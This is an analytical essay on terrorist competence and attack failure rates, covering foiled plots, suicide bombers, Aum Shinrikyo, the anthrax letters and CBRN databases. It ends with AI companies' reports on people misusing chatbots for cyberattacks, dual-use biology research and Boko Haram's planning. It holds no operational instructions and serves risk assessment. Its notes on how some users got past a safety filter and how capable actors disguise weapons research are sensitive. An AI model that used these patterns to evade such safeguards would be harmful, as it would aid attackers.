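Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *The Terrorism Delusion*, reviewed the 50 cases that had come to light since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists targeted, or appeared to target, the United States. With few exceptions, the people who wrote up the cases used words such as incompetent, amateurish, unrealistic and foolish to describe the plotters. Some plotters hoped to topple skyscrapers or destroy airports, which was far beyond their abilities. One group in Los Angeles listed only targets within 20 miles of its shared apartment, and some of those targets did not exist.

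In three of the cases, the authorities had found only a connection that might have grown into a plot. In 16 they broke up a plot. In 24 others, police operatives or informants had essentially created the plot or done much to advance it. Only seven cases led to actual or attempted violence. Three of those attacks failed, one injured nine people, and three killed a total of 16. A US Army psychiatrist killed 13 of the 16 at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He was highly educated, but his medical training played no part in the shooting.

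The 24 cases that involved police operatives make the record hard to interpret. Civil liberties groups have argued that people who plot alongside informants may be quite unlike people who would attack on their own. That dispute is the background to *American Jihadi Terrorism*, which compares killings with unsuccessful plots. Excluding those 24 cases raises the share that reached an attempt from 14 percent to 27 percent (seven of 26).

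Foiled plots also contain more than their share of bunglers, because bunglers are easier to catch. Successful attacks are a fairer test. Michael Kenney, a political scientist whose research Mueller and Stewart cite, interviewed dozens of officials and read court records about Islamist militants in Europe, mainly in Britain and Spain. His cases included the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. Even there he found militants who lacked know-how, often made mistakes, planned poorly and learned slowly. They got traffic fines in the country they meant to attack, acted suspiciously when police questioned them, and travelled together. Spanish police fined one of the Madrid bombers while he was driving back with the explosives but let him go, and the group killed about 190 people.

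Attackers with poor tradecraft, the practical skill of preparing an attack without attracting notice, give the police openings, but someone still has to recognise the mistakes. The Madrid bombers made enough errors to be on Byman's list, yet they killed more people than any other attackers in these cases except the September 11 hijackers.

### Skilled attackers and groups that learn

Ability does make a difference, though. The best evidence comes from *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007), which studied 148 Palestinian suicide bombers from September 2000 to August 2005. It used unusually complete reports by the Israeli Security Agency, which cover bombers who failed as well as those who killed. Forty-two of the 148 (28 percent) failed because their devices did not go off, someone stopped them, they panicked before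 reaching the target, or they changed their minds.

The bombers who failed were 18.8 years old on average, about three years younger than the others, and 7 percent of them had gone beyond high school, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Of the 27 or so bombers with some higher education, three failed (11 percent), compared with 39 of the 121 or so without it (32 percent). After adjusting for the organisation, the type of target and whether the bomber acted alone, Benmelech and Berrebi found that each extra year of age lowered the chance of failure by four to five percentage points, and higher education lowered it by 15 to 16 points.

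The organisations seem to have known this. A 25-year-old was 28 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old to be given a target in a large city, where attacks killed more people. Education made no difference there, but educated bombers were 13 points less likely to be sent to military targets, where attacks killed very few. Among bombers who reached a large city, the educated killed about six more people than the uneducated. In smaller places they killed fewer, though these estimates are based on only 106 people.

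A suicide bomber does a small part of the work. Other people recruit him, make the device and choose the target, and a guide may drive him there. The study therefore measures how much ability matters in the final stage of an operation that an organisation has already prepared. A lone actor has to manage every stage, so ability may matter more to him, but the Palestinian records cannot show how much. They also cannot separate the effect of what a bomber learned at university from the effect of the qualities that got him admitted. If those qualities matter more, a chatbot that supplies knowledge without judgement or nerve would provide only part of what a less able attacker lacks.

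In the same records, only 18 percent of suicide bombers had some higher education, compared with 55 percent of those with known records in Berrebi's earlier work on the same conflict. Benmelech and Berrebi attribute part of the difference to the earlier data, which left out bombers who failed or killed nobody. That can't be the main reason, since even the bombers who avoided capture had a rate of only 23 percent. Their other explanation, that groups needing more bombers couldn't be as selective, fits better. Palestinian groups sent 43 suicide bombers between 1993 and September 2000 and 168 in the next five years.

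Groups also differ in how well they learn. The Provisional IRA, whose bombers normally expected to survive, improved its devices as British security forces found ways to defeat them. A group that relies on suicide attacks loses its most practised people in each attack, which may be one reason the Taliban's bombers did not improve. Kenney similarly argues that Islamist militants in Europe preferred suicide missions, which left few of them with experience to pass on. Much of what they lacked was tacit knowledge, which lone actors have no colleagues to teach them.

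### How plots end

Counting how plots end gives a better idea of what usually goes wrong. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage.

| How the plot ended | Plots | Share |
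|---|---|---|
| Police, intelligence or others stopped it before an attempt | 128 | 73% |
| The plotters tried and failed | 15 | 9% |
| The plotters called it off | 9 | 5% |
| Unknown or in dispute | 24 | 14% |

Most of these plotters failed to keep their plans secret and were stopped before they could show whether they were able to carry out an attack. Informants, undercover officers or tips from the public helped foil 66 of the 89 plots that the authorities stopped inside the United States. Chance encounters, such as traffic stops, helped foil eight, and in five the would-be attackers had announced their intentions. In the Fort Dix case, named after an army base in New Jersey, plotters took a video of their weapons training to a shop to have it copied. The clerk called the police, and the FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months.

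Researchers who study lone actors call this kind of disclosure "leakage". *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk assessment for the research organisation GovAI, collects three estimates of how often it happens, and a fourth comes from the British defence think tank RUSI (2016). The four estimates range from 21 to 76 percent, largely because they count different things.

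| What counted as leakage | Share of lone actors | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing some details of the planned attack | 21% | Ellis and colleagues, 2016 |
| Revealing specific intentions about the attack | 26% | Schuurman and colleagues, 2018 |
| Indicating extreme views or an intention to act | 46% | RUSI |
| Any kind of leakage behaviour | 76% | Hamm and Spaaij, 2015 |

The first and third figures come from the same European project on lone-actor terrorism, so the difference between them comes more from what was asked than from who was studied. Definitions don't explain every difference, however. Among 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks, family or friends knew of the specific intent in 64 percent of cases, far higher than Schuurman's figure for something similar. The figures for intentions and details are the better guide to how often a friend could have warned the police,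 because the other, higher figures include people who only sounded extreme, and many people who sound extreme never attack anyone.

Righetti uses leakage as a rough stand-in for poor operational security. This is reasonable, but a leak gets an attacker caught only if the listener takes it seriously and reports it. According to RUSI, 45 percent of leakage by religiously inspired lone actors went to friends or family, compared with 18 percent for right-wing ones, so the likely witnesses differ between the two groups.

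Lone actors evade arrest for longer than groups do. Righetti cites a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues in which American lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. Eighty percent of the lone actors lasted more than a year, compared with half of the groups. A few very long cases, such as that of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded arrest for about 17 years, can raise the average. The first preparatory act may also be minor and come years before any serious plan. Still, it makes sense that groups are caught sooner, since each additional member could talk, leave a trail or turn out to be an informant.

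Most attacks that go ahead kill nobody. In Righetti's figures from the Global Terrorism Database, the standard public record of attacks, about 25 percent of attacks in Europe and 11 percent in the United States caused any deaths. These shares understate how often attackers got what they wanted, because not all of them meant to kill. Many bombings in the database targeted buildings or came with a warning.

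### How policing changes the record

The Global Terrorism Database includes attacks that failed but, as Dahl points out, leaves out plots that the authorities stopped before an attempt. Petter Nesser, who has kept a record of jihadist plots in Europe since 2003, explains what this does to research in a talk published as the University of Oslo's *Foiled Plots*. He and a colleague, Thomas Hegghammer, compared attack records with records that include foiled plots. On average, about 50 percent of jihadist plots in Europe and 75 percent in the United States never became attacks. (Nesser also speaks of two foiled plots for each attack in Europe, but a rate of 50 percent means one.)

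Lone actors are overrepresented among extremists who carry out attacks, because group plots are detected more often. In a 2016 study by Nesser's institute, single attackers in Europe went undetected in 57 percent of cases and groups in 26 percent. Suppose that lone actors and groups each start 100 plots. At those rates, 57 lone attacks and 26 group attacks go ahead, so lone actors account for 69 percent of the attacks but only half of the plots. Groups also attempt more complex attacks, so simple attacks are overrepresented too. A researcher who looked only at attacks could conclude that extremists have become loners with basic skills, when police had in fact stopped most of the group plots.

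This pattern continued between January 2022 and March 2025, when European jihadists carried out 21 attacks, all by lone individuals, while about half of the 73 plots that the authorities stopped involved more than one person. The authorities stopped 30 of the 31 plots that involved a minor, compared with 43 of the 63 that involved only adults. Leads in the cases with minors came mostly from the suspects' online posts. Younger plotters failed more often, as younger Palestinian bombers did, though here carelessness about secrecy seems to have mattered more than a lack of nerve or skill at the target.

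Failure rates also depend on policing. Britain stopped 74 percent of jihadist plots and France 41 percent, according to Nesser, and a study of Jordan put the figure there at nearly 85 percent. Nothing suggests that British jihadists are that much less skilled than French ones. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that adjusting for each state's security capability does not solve this problem. Their analysis of jihadism in Europe suggests that a common research design can give different answers for attacks and plots.

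Plot records are also incomplete. American officials sometimes say they have foiled plots they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart doubt it, because agencies usually publicise their successes, and when a Washington Post reporter asked for examples even in general terms, she received none. But foiled plots can also go unrecorded without being secret. American state and local agencies have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop themselves. One FBI estimate is that only one terrorism case in four ends in terrorism charges, and prosecutors handle the others as immigration offences or ordinary crimes. Mueller and Stewart think that such plotters were even less dangerous than the known ones. That is plausible for people whom prosecutors could charge with nothing more serious, but nobody outside government can check it.

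### The few attacks that cause most deaths

A small number of attacks cause most of the deaths, so even a perfect record of typical attackers would be little help in estimating total harm. Excluding September 11, Skeptic, an American magazine, counts 373 deaths from terrorism in the United States over nearly half a century, or 7.8 a year. Adding the roughly 3,000 people who died that day raises the average to 70.3. One plot by 19 hijackers caused about 89 percent of the deaths.

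Palestinian attacks followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of about 25,000 attacks on Israelis between September 2000 and August 2005, only 151 (0.6 percent) were suicide bombings, but these caused more than half of the deaths. The five deadliest suicide bombers who acted alone were only 3 percent of the bombers, but they killed 114 people, about 23 percent of the deaths that Benmelech and Berrebi analysed. Their average age was nearly 26, and three had a degree or were studying for a master's.

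Statisticians say that data like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common way to describe such data is a power law:

share of deadly attacks that kill at least x people = (1 ÷ x)^k

The exponent k sets how quickly large attacks become rare. If k is 1, an attack that kills at least ten people is ten times as rare as one that kills at least one. If k is 2, it is a hundred times as rare. An invented record of 1,111 deadly attacks with k close to 1 would look like this:

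| Deaths per attack | Attacks | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The median attack kills one person, but the average is 3.6, and the 11 worst attacks cause half of the deaths. A random sample of 20 attacks would miss all 11 about four times in five, so a researcher could describe the typical attacker accurately from such a sample and learn nothing about the attackers who caused half the deaths.

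Averages from heavy-tailed data are also unstable. When k is between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly as the record grows, and one new attack can change it substantially. When k is 1 or less, there is no stable average. In the example, an attack that killed 10,000 people would be about ten times as rare as one that killed 1,000, so a record of this length would probably contain none, but such attacks would still add as much to the expected death toll as any row in the table.

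Skill matters in the deadliest attacks, but it isn't the only factor. Atta's group was careful, well trained and backed by an organisation, and the deadliest Palestinian bombers were older and better educated than the rest. The Madrid bombers, however, were neither careful nor well trained. For the risk formula, the skill of a typical attacker is a fair guide to how often attacks succeed but a poor guide to how many people die.

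### From past failure to future failure

Mueller and Stewart concluded that September 11 looked increasingly like an aberration, and they had a good argument. If many able plotters were still hidden, it is hard to see why they did so little, especially in the first months after the attacks, before the new security measures were in place. But 50 cases can't rule out a rare disaster. If each plot had a 2 percent chance of killing hundreds of people, the chance that none of the 50 would do so is more than a third. If each had a 5 percent chance, it is about 8 percent.

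They also wrote in 2012 that no terrorist act apart from September 11 had killed more than a few hundred people. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other Palestinian groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Hamas was a large armed organisation that governed territory, so the attack is weak evidence about what lone actors can do. But it shows how quickly a conclusion about the worst case can go out of date. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) warns of the opposite mistake, suggesting that democratic governments may be unable to treat rare, highly destructive attacks as outliers rather than the norm.

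Past attackers also failed for reasons that can change. Mueller and Stewart note that the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the 1970s, most of them bombings, and that small groups were quite successful at setting off bombs. In the decade after September 2001, no terrorist there detonated even a primitive bomb. Extremists are unlikely to have become so much less capable in thirty years. Better policing, tighter control of materials and different kinds of extremist probably explain more of the change.

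In *Maybe Some Dumb Ones Are Left*, a blog post responding to Byman and Fair, Saideman (2010) wondered whether killing or arresting inept militants would make the remaining ones smarter on average. The Taliban's flat success rate is evidence against this, at least for organisations with a steady supply of recruits. The idea is more plausible for small networks that recruit slowly, but even there the average could rise without any increase in danger. For example, if the police remove 80 of 100 inept plotters and 5 of 10 able ones, the able share rises from 9 to 20 percent, but the number of able plotters falls by half.

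AI would affect some of these causes of failure more than others. It could help with the know-how that Byman and Fair's graduates lacked, and a plotter who turns to a chatbot instead of an acquaintance gives informants one less chance to learn of the plot. But a chatbot conversation leaves a record with the company that runs the model, and the young plotters in Europe gave themselves away mostly through what they did online. Dahl's figures suggest that lapses in secrecy stopped far more plots than technical failures did. If that still holds, a model that improved only technical skill would mainly help the minority who already get as far as an attempt, and do less for the many whom the police stop earlier.

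## Who has tried to use chemical or biological weapons?

Very few violent extremists have used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents who did, such weapons featured in 433 of the 181,691 incidents (0.24 percent) in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2017. Chemical weapons account for most of the harm. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) counted 965 deaths in events involving chemical agents between 1990 and 2020, and 19 in events involving biological agents.

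### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election, won almost no votes, and then set out to hasten the apocalypse that its leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek summarises a study based on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. He calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive discovered outside a government.

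The cult had money and educated members. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to release two biological agents in and around Tokyo, but apparently made nobody ill. Members who accidentally breathed in the material stayed healthy. One who fell into a production tank nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning.

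Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain of either organism. He argues that even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Endo was trained to work with viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria, and he lacked the tacit knowledge for that. He would count as an expert under most definitions, but he was close to a beginner at growing them.

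The chemical programme did better. Its lead chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and in March 1995 members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. At the launch of his study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

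Police had little to do with the cult's biological failures. Officers took samples from one of its buildings after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Police then arrested Asahara and his inner circle. By then, Asahara had already concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

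Aum shows that money, persistence and university degrees may not be enough. But Bleek also blames the cult's bungling and short attention span, which another group might not share. An adviser who could diagnose failed experiments might have told members early on that their material was harmless. AI developers try to measure that kind of help with troubleshooting tests.

### The 2001 letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, called this the deadliest biological attack in modern US history in its 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for many years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors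 could charge him, so the case was never tested in court. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he did so without an organisation or a large budget, both of which Aum had. He had worked with anthrax for years, and his job gave him access to it. Technical difficulty did not stop him, and investigators took years to reach him. Some of the notes told recipients to take penicillin, so the death toll may have been low partly because the sender did not want to kill many people. Nobody has established why the letters stopped.

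*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) calls the case the one outstanding exception in 25 years of attempts and criticizes most analysts for leaving it out when they discuss terrorists. Leaving it out removes the main example of a skilled insider. An AI model would have added little to what such a person already knew. He also falls between OpenAI's two thresholds.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

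The 9/11 Commission found that when al-Qaeda needed a scientist, it asked its South-East Asian ally Jemaah Islamiyah, which supplied Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biological sciences. He spent several months of 2001 working on a biological weapon in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended the project that autumn, and no public evidence suggests that he had produced anything usable.

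Al-Qaeda was also cautious. Righetti writes that its leaders at first doubted the September 11 plan because of its scale and complexity. He also writes that both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease would also have killed people they counted as their own.

Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, carried out another series between 2014 and 2017. By then the group governed cities and could recruit people who had worked on Saddam Hussein's weapons. A coalition air strike killed one of them, a chemical weapons engineer known as Abu Malik, in January 2015. The attacks declined as the group lost its territory. In *Foundational Datasets*, a report on the CBRN databases kept by the University of Maryland's START consortium, Binder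 (2025) found very little sign that any insurgent group had seriously pursued biological weapons. He attributes this mainly to limited technical resources.

The Islamic State also directed plots abroad. In 2017, a controller in Syria guided a cell in Sydney that planned a chemical attack, switched to bombing an aircraft, failed, and returned to the chemical plan. The controller gave the cell roughly the kind of help people fear a chatbot could give, but the cell had still not managed a chemical attack when the authorities stopped it.

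### Counting the attempts

START's Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database covers ideologically motivated events since 1990. Righetti used a version with 581 events, which he describes as attempts to obtain a weapon, and compared it with an older survey of biological cases by the researcher Seth Carus.

| Cases | Total | Counted as successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, all events | 581 | 263 | 45% |
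| START, individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| START, biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| START, individuals and biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Carus, interested terrorist groups | 14 | 8 | 57% |

The START rows probably count attacks and attempted attacks, so a group that obtained an agent but never used it would count as a failure. In Binder's newer version, 284 of 593 events were attacks or attempted attacks, including 28 of about 132 biological events. Righetti's figures are so close to these that they almost certainly count attacks too. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, START's category for plots includes groups that only discussed the possibility. The events are also not independent, because the Chinese government attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group.

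*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a survey that Carus later extended to the end of 2000, found allegations against terrorists in 54 cases and good evidence in 27. Thirteen of the 27 were only threats or hoaxes. In the other 14, six groups showed interest in an agent, three acquired one, and five used one or tried to. These last eight cases are 57 percent of the 14, 30 percent of the 27 and 15 percent of the 54. Counting all eight as having acquired an agent is generous, because one of them is Aum.

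Only one of the eight is known to have made anyone ill. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, gave at least 751 people food poisoning to try to keep them from voting in a local election. Nobody died. A nurse set up the work and a laboratory technician grew the bacteria. They had less formal training than Endo and far less money, but they chose a much easier task.

Failed attempts are less likely than attacks to reach any of these records. Binder lists 22 events by anti-abortion extremists, and all 22 were attacks. Other such extremists probably planned attacks and gave up without anyone hearing about it. Police have watched Islamists much more closely, and only 70 of the 199 events attributed to them were attacks. Righetti reports that public sources show about eight American incidents involving one plant toxin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists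 he interviewed believed that the true number of attempts was more than ten a year.

If failed attempts are missing from the database, the success rate it gives is too high. The biological row has 26 successes and 104 failures, a success rate of 20 percent. If the database contains every success but only half of the failures, there were 234 attempts and the true rate is 11 percent. If it contains only one failure in ten, there were 1,066 attempts and the true rate is 2.4 percent. An analyst who lowers the success rate to account for missing failures therefore has to raise the attempt rate too, and the expected number of successes stays the same.

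### How many had scientific training

START also keeps a database of 541 people who pursued or used CBRN weapons, a third of them ordinary criminals. Their education is known in only 148 cases. Of these, 51 had some undergraduate education and 54 had some postgraduate education. Together they make up 71 percent of the known cases but 19 percent of all 541 people. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field. Binder concludes that such people generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. That can be true despite the 71 percent figure, because reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

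Binder could identify only one person with an advanced education among the twelve in the database who carried out plots that killed five or more people. Their plots killed 203 people in total, and all twelve had a criminal motive.

Carus looked at expertise in biological cases only, and included criminals and unidentified hoaxers. Of 180 confirmed cases, 23 involved someone with medical or scientific training, 36 involved people with no known training, and 121 were unclear. Most of the unclear cases were anthrax hoaxes, which take no skill. In 16 of the 23 trained cases, the person was a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. People with no known training obtained an agent in at most six of their 36 cases and used one once. Small groups generally had one person with technical skills, whom the others directed or helped. None of the 43 people who acted alone was clearly a terrorist.

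Righetti notes 13 recorded instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a STEM degree. That is six or seven people, so reclassifying one of them would change the share by about eight percentage points. Even if the 13 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. They are not a random sample, because they exclude everyone who gave up unnoticed. A STEM degree may also have nothing to do with biology.

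The range makes a large difference to the estimated danger from each group. Righetti's model has about ten people without a STEM degree for every STEM graduate. If graduates were half of all pursuers, each would be ten times as likely as a non-graduate to try. They would be 2.5 times as likely if they were 20 percent of pursuers, and 40 times as likely if they were 80 percent. The 13 cases suggest that people with some scientific education are over-represented, but they cannot show by how much.

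### Why such attacks are rare

One explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make. Aum's failures support this, as do the practitioners Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?* But the practitioners disagree enormously about how many people could do it. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities have the skills and equipment to misuse a viral genome. Michael Montague, another specialist, put the figure at 40 to 70. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and assumed that one in ten knew how to do the hardest step, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. The two disagreed mainly about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

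If difficulty is the main barrier, attacks should become more common as AI makes them easier. Some people who now fail would succeed, and others would try for the first time. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance.

Others think that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them this way. David Manheim, a risk researcher, similarly said that most people don't want to commit terrorism. On this view, AI should change little among scientists, because they already have the skills to attack but don't use them that way.

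Even if very few people want to carry out a biological attack, giving millions more the ability could lead to attacks. Suppose that the United States had an average of 250,000 people with advanced biological training over the past 25 years, and that Ivins was the only one to carry out an attack. That is one attack per year for every 6.25 million trained people. If AI gave 20 million STEM graduates the same ability and they attacked at the same rate, there would be about three attacks a year. A rate based on one case could easily be many times too high or too low. Ivins also worked with the organism every day, so he was presumably more likely to think of using it than a typical graduate would be.

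Olvera mainly argues that a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack usually serves an attacker better than a biological weapon, which is hard to time or aim and can harm the attacker's own side. Binder's data offer some support, since at least 12 of the 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned led to a plot with conventional weapons. Olvera argues that AI makes those other weapons easier to use as well, so attackers have no new reason to switch to biological ones.

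If she is right, most attackers would ignore a modest fall in the difficulty of chemical or biological attacks. The exceptions would be people who could not achieve their aims with bombs. Carus found at least two such groups: Aum, and R.I.S.E., a small American group of the 1970s that wanted to kill most of humanity so that it could start again. Chicago police arrested the leaders of R.I.S.E. before they could release anything. Such groups are so rare that a decade without an attack would be weak evidence about whether the danger had grown.

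The three explanations can all be partly true, and Batalis doubts that the few known biological attacks can show whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier. Failed and abandoned attempts would be more informative, but the databases are most likely to miss them. If difficulty is what stops people, there should be many such attempts, and AI should turn some of them into attacks. There should be few if people lack the motive.

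## How skilled are the people caught misusing AI?

Terrorism databases tend to miss people who give up or fail early. AI companies can see some of these people, because anyone who plans an attack with a chatbot reveals the plan to the company that runs it. Companies have begun to publish what they learn from the accounts they ban, and the largest collection of these findings is about cyberattacks.

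### Accounts banned for cyberattacks

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the user poses (including technical skill), how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Because this score adds them, an account can score highly without a known victim, and so can an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working attack tool. The score measures how much an account should worry Anthropic, not how often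 attacks succeed, so it can't be used directly in the risk formula.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. The median number of methods per user stayed at 16, but more users, including low- and mid-skilled ones, asked for help with work inside networks they had already broken into. Such requests had previously been typical of a small, high-risk group. Guru and colleagues conclude that users are moving towards riskier activity without becoming more skilled, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

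Skill was a weak guide to risk. With skill taken out of the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the number of methods a person used, the correlation was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 methods on average and the most skilled about 20.

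Anthropic concludes that the old signs of a dangerous attacker, such as technical range, no longer work well. The figures show that they work poorly now, but the study has no comparable figures from before attackers had AI, so it cannot show that they used to work better. The skill ratings are also approximate, because Anthropic inferred them largely from how people used Claude, and an expert may ask simple questions while a beginner may paste in someone else's code. Random errors like these weaken the measured correlation between skill and risk. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with people's true skill, a true correlation of 0.47 would be measured as 0.28.

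Skill may still matter among the highest-risk users. The only account holder that Guru and colleagues describe in detail is a suspected state-sponsored group whose spying campaign Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It scored 100 but used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Building that software took skill, but others may soon not need it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, anyone can now download tools that do much of the same job.

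That report describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, exposed the address of their own server and several of their own access credentials but, like the Madrid bombers, still did serious damage, carrying out a series of breaches. Another suspected member took data belonging to roughly 200 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what a less skilled attacker can now achieve but not how often this happens.

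### Scientists and dangerous biology

The same report includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic calls them "working scientists" and does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous, one involved a different family of viruses, and two involved toxins. State programmes or institutions were involved in several of the projects.

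Anthropic's safety filter did not stop all of this work. In the first virus case, it blocked a request for help with a grant application, although Claude later helped edit some of the project's research outputs. In the second, it limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them and got help that Anthropic judged mostly clerical. The filter allowed the third virus project, in which Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. It also hardly interfered with the toxin research. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts.

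Anthropic judged intent by the subject of the research, the institution behind it and the user's efforts to hide. The blocked grant application caused concern because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. In one toxin project, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins and proteins vaguely in progress reports.

None of these signs is conclusive. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, even for harmless research. In the two toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was a breach of these regional rules. Vague progress reports could conceal weapons work, but scientists also write vaguely to protect unpublished results. A user may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of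 the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because someone more capable would present a dangerous project as ordinary science. If so, a company will mostly find amateurs if it searches for stated threats, and many innocent scientists if it searches for suspicious science. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

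Anthropic designed its filter to keep known weapons out of the reach of novices, but the five users were almost the opposite of novices. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate difficult judgements, so scientists may not be the main people seeking such help. But the cases show that some skilled people with access to laboratories want to use AI for this kind of work, even when they have to break a company's rules.

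### Boko Haram's AI specialists

The best evidence on an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. She interviewed 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, some several times. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions used chatbots for planning, weapons support and reviews of past attacks. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but they mostly describe events in 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

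Operatives linked to the Islamic State gave selected Boko Haram commanders training, laptops and continuing technical support, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Each faction then set up specialist units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts them at five to 20 people each, and CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, quoting the news organisation The New Humanitarian, describes their members as trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools. They passed questions to a commander or specialist, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer.

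Boko Haram's AI users were already capable by the standards of violent extremists. They had years of combat experience, colleagues to learn from and a safe place to practise, all of which a lone actor lacks. The former members interviewed included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security. Training also made the units fluent with AI, a skill most militants probably lacked in 2023. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, organisations pick the most capable volunteers for their operations, and Boko Haram seems to have chosen its AI users in a similar way.

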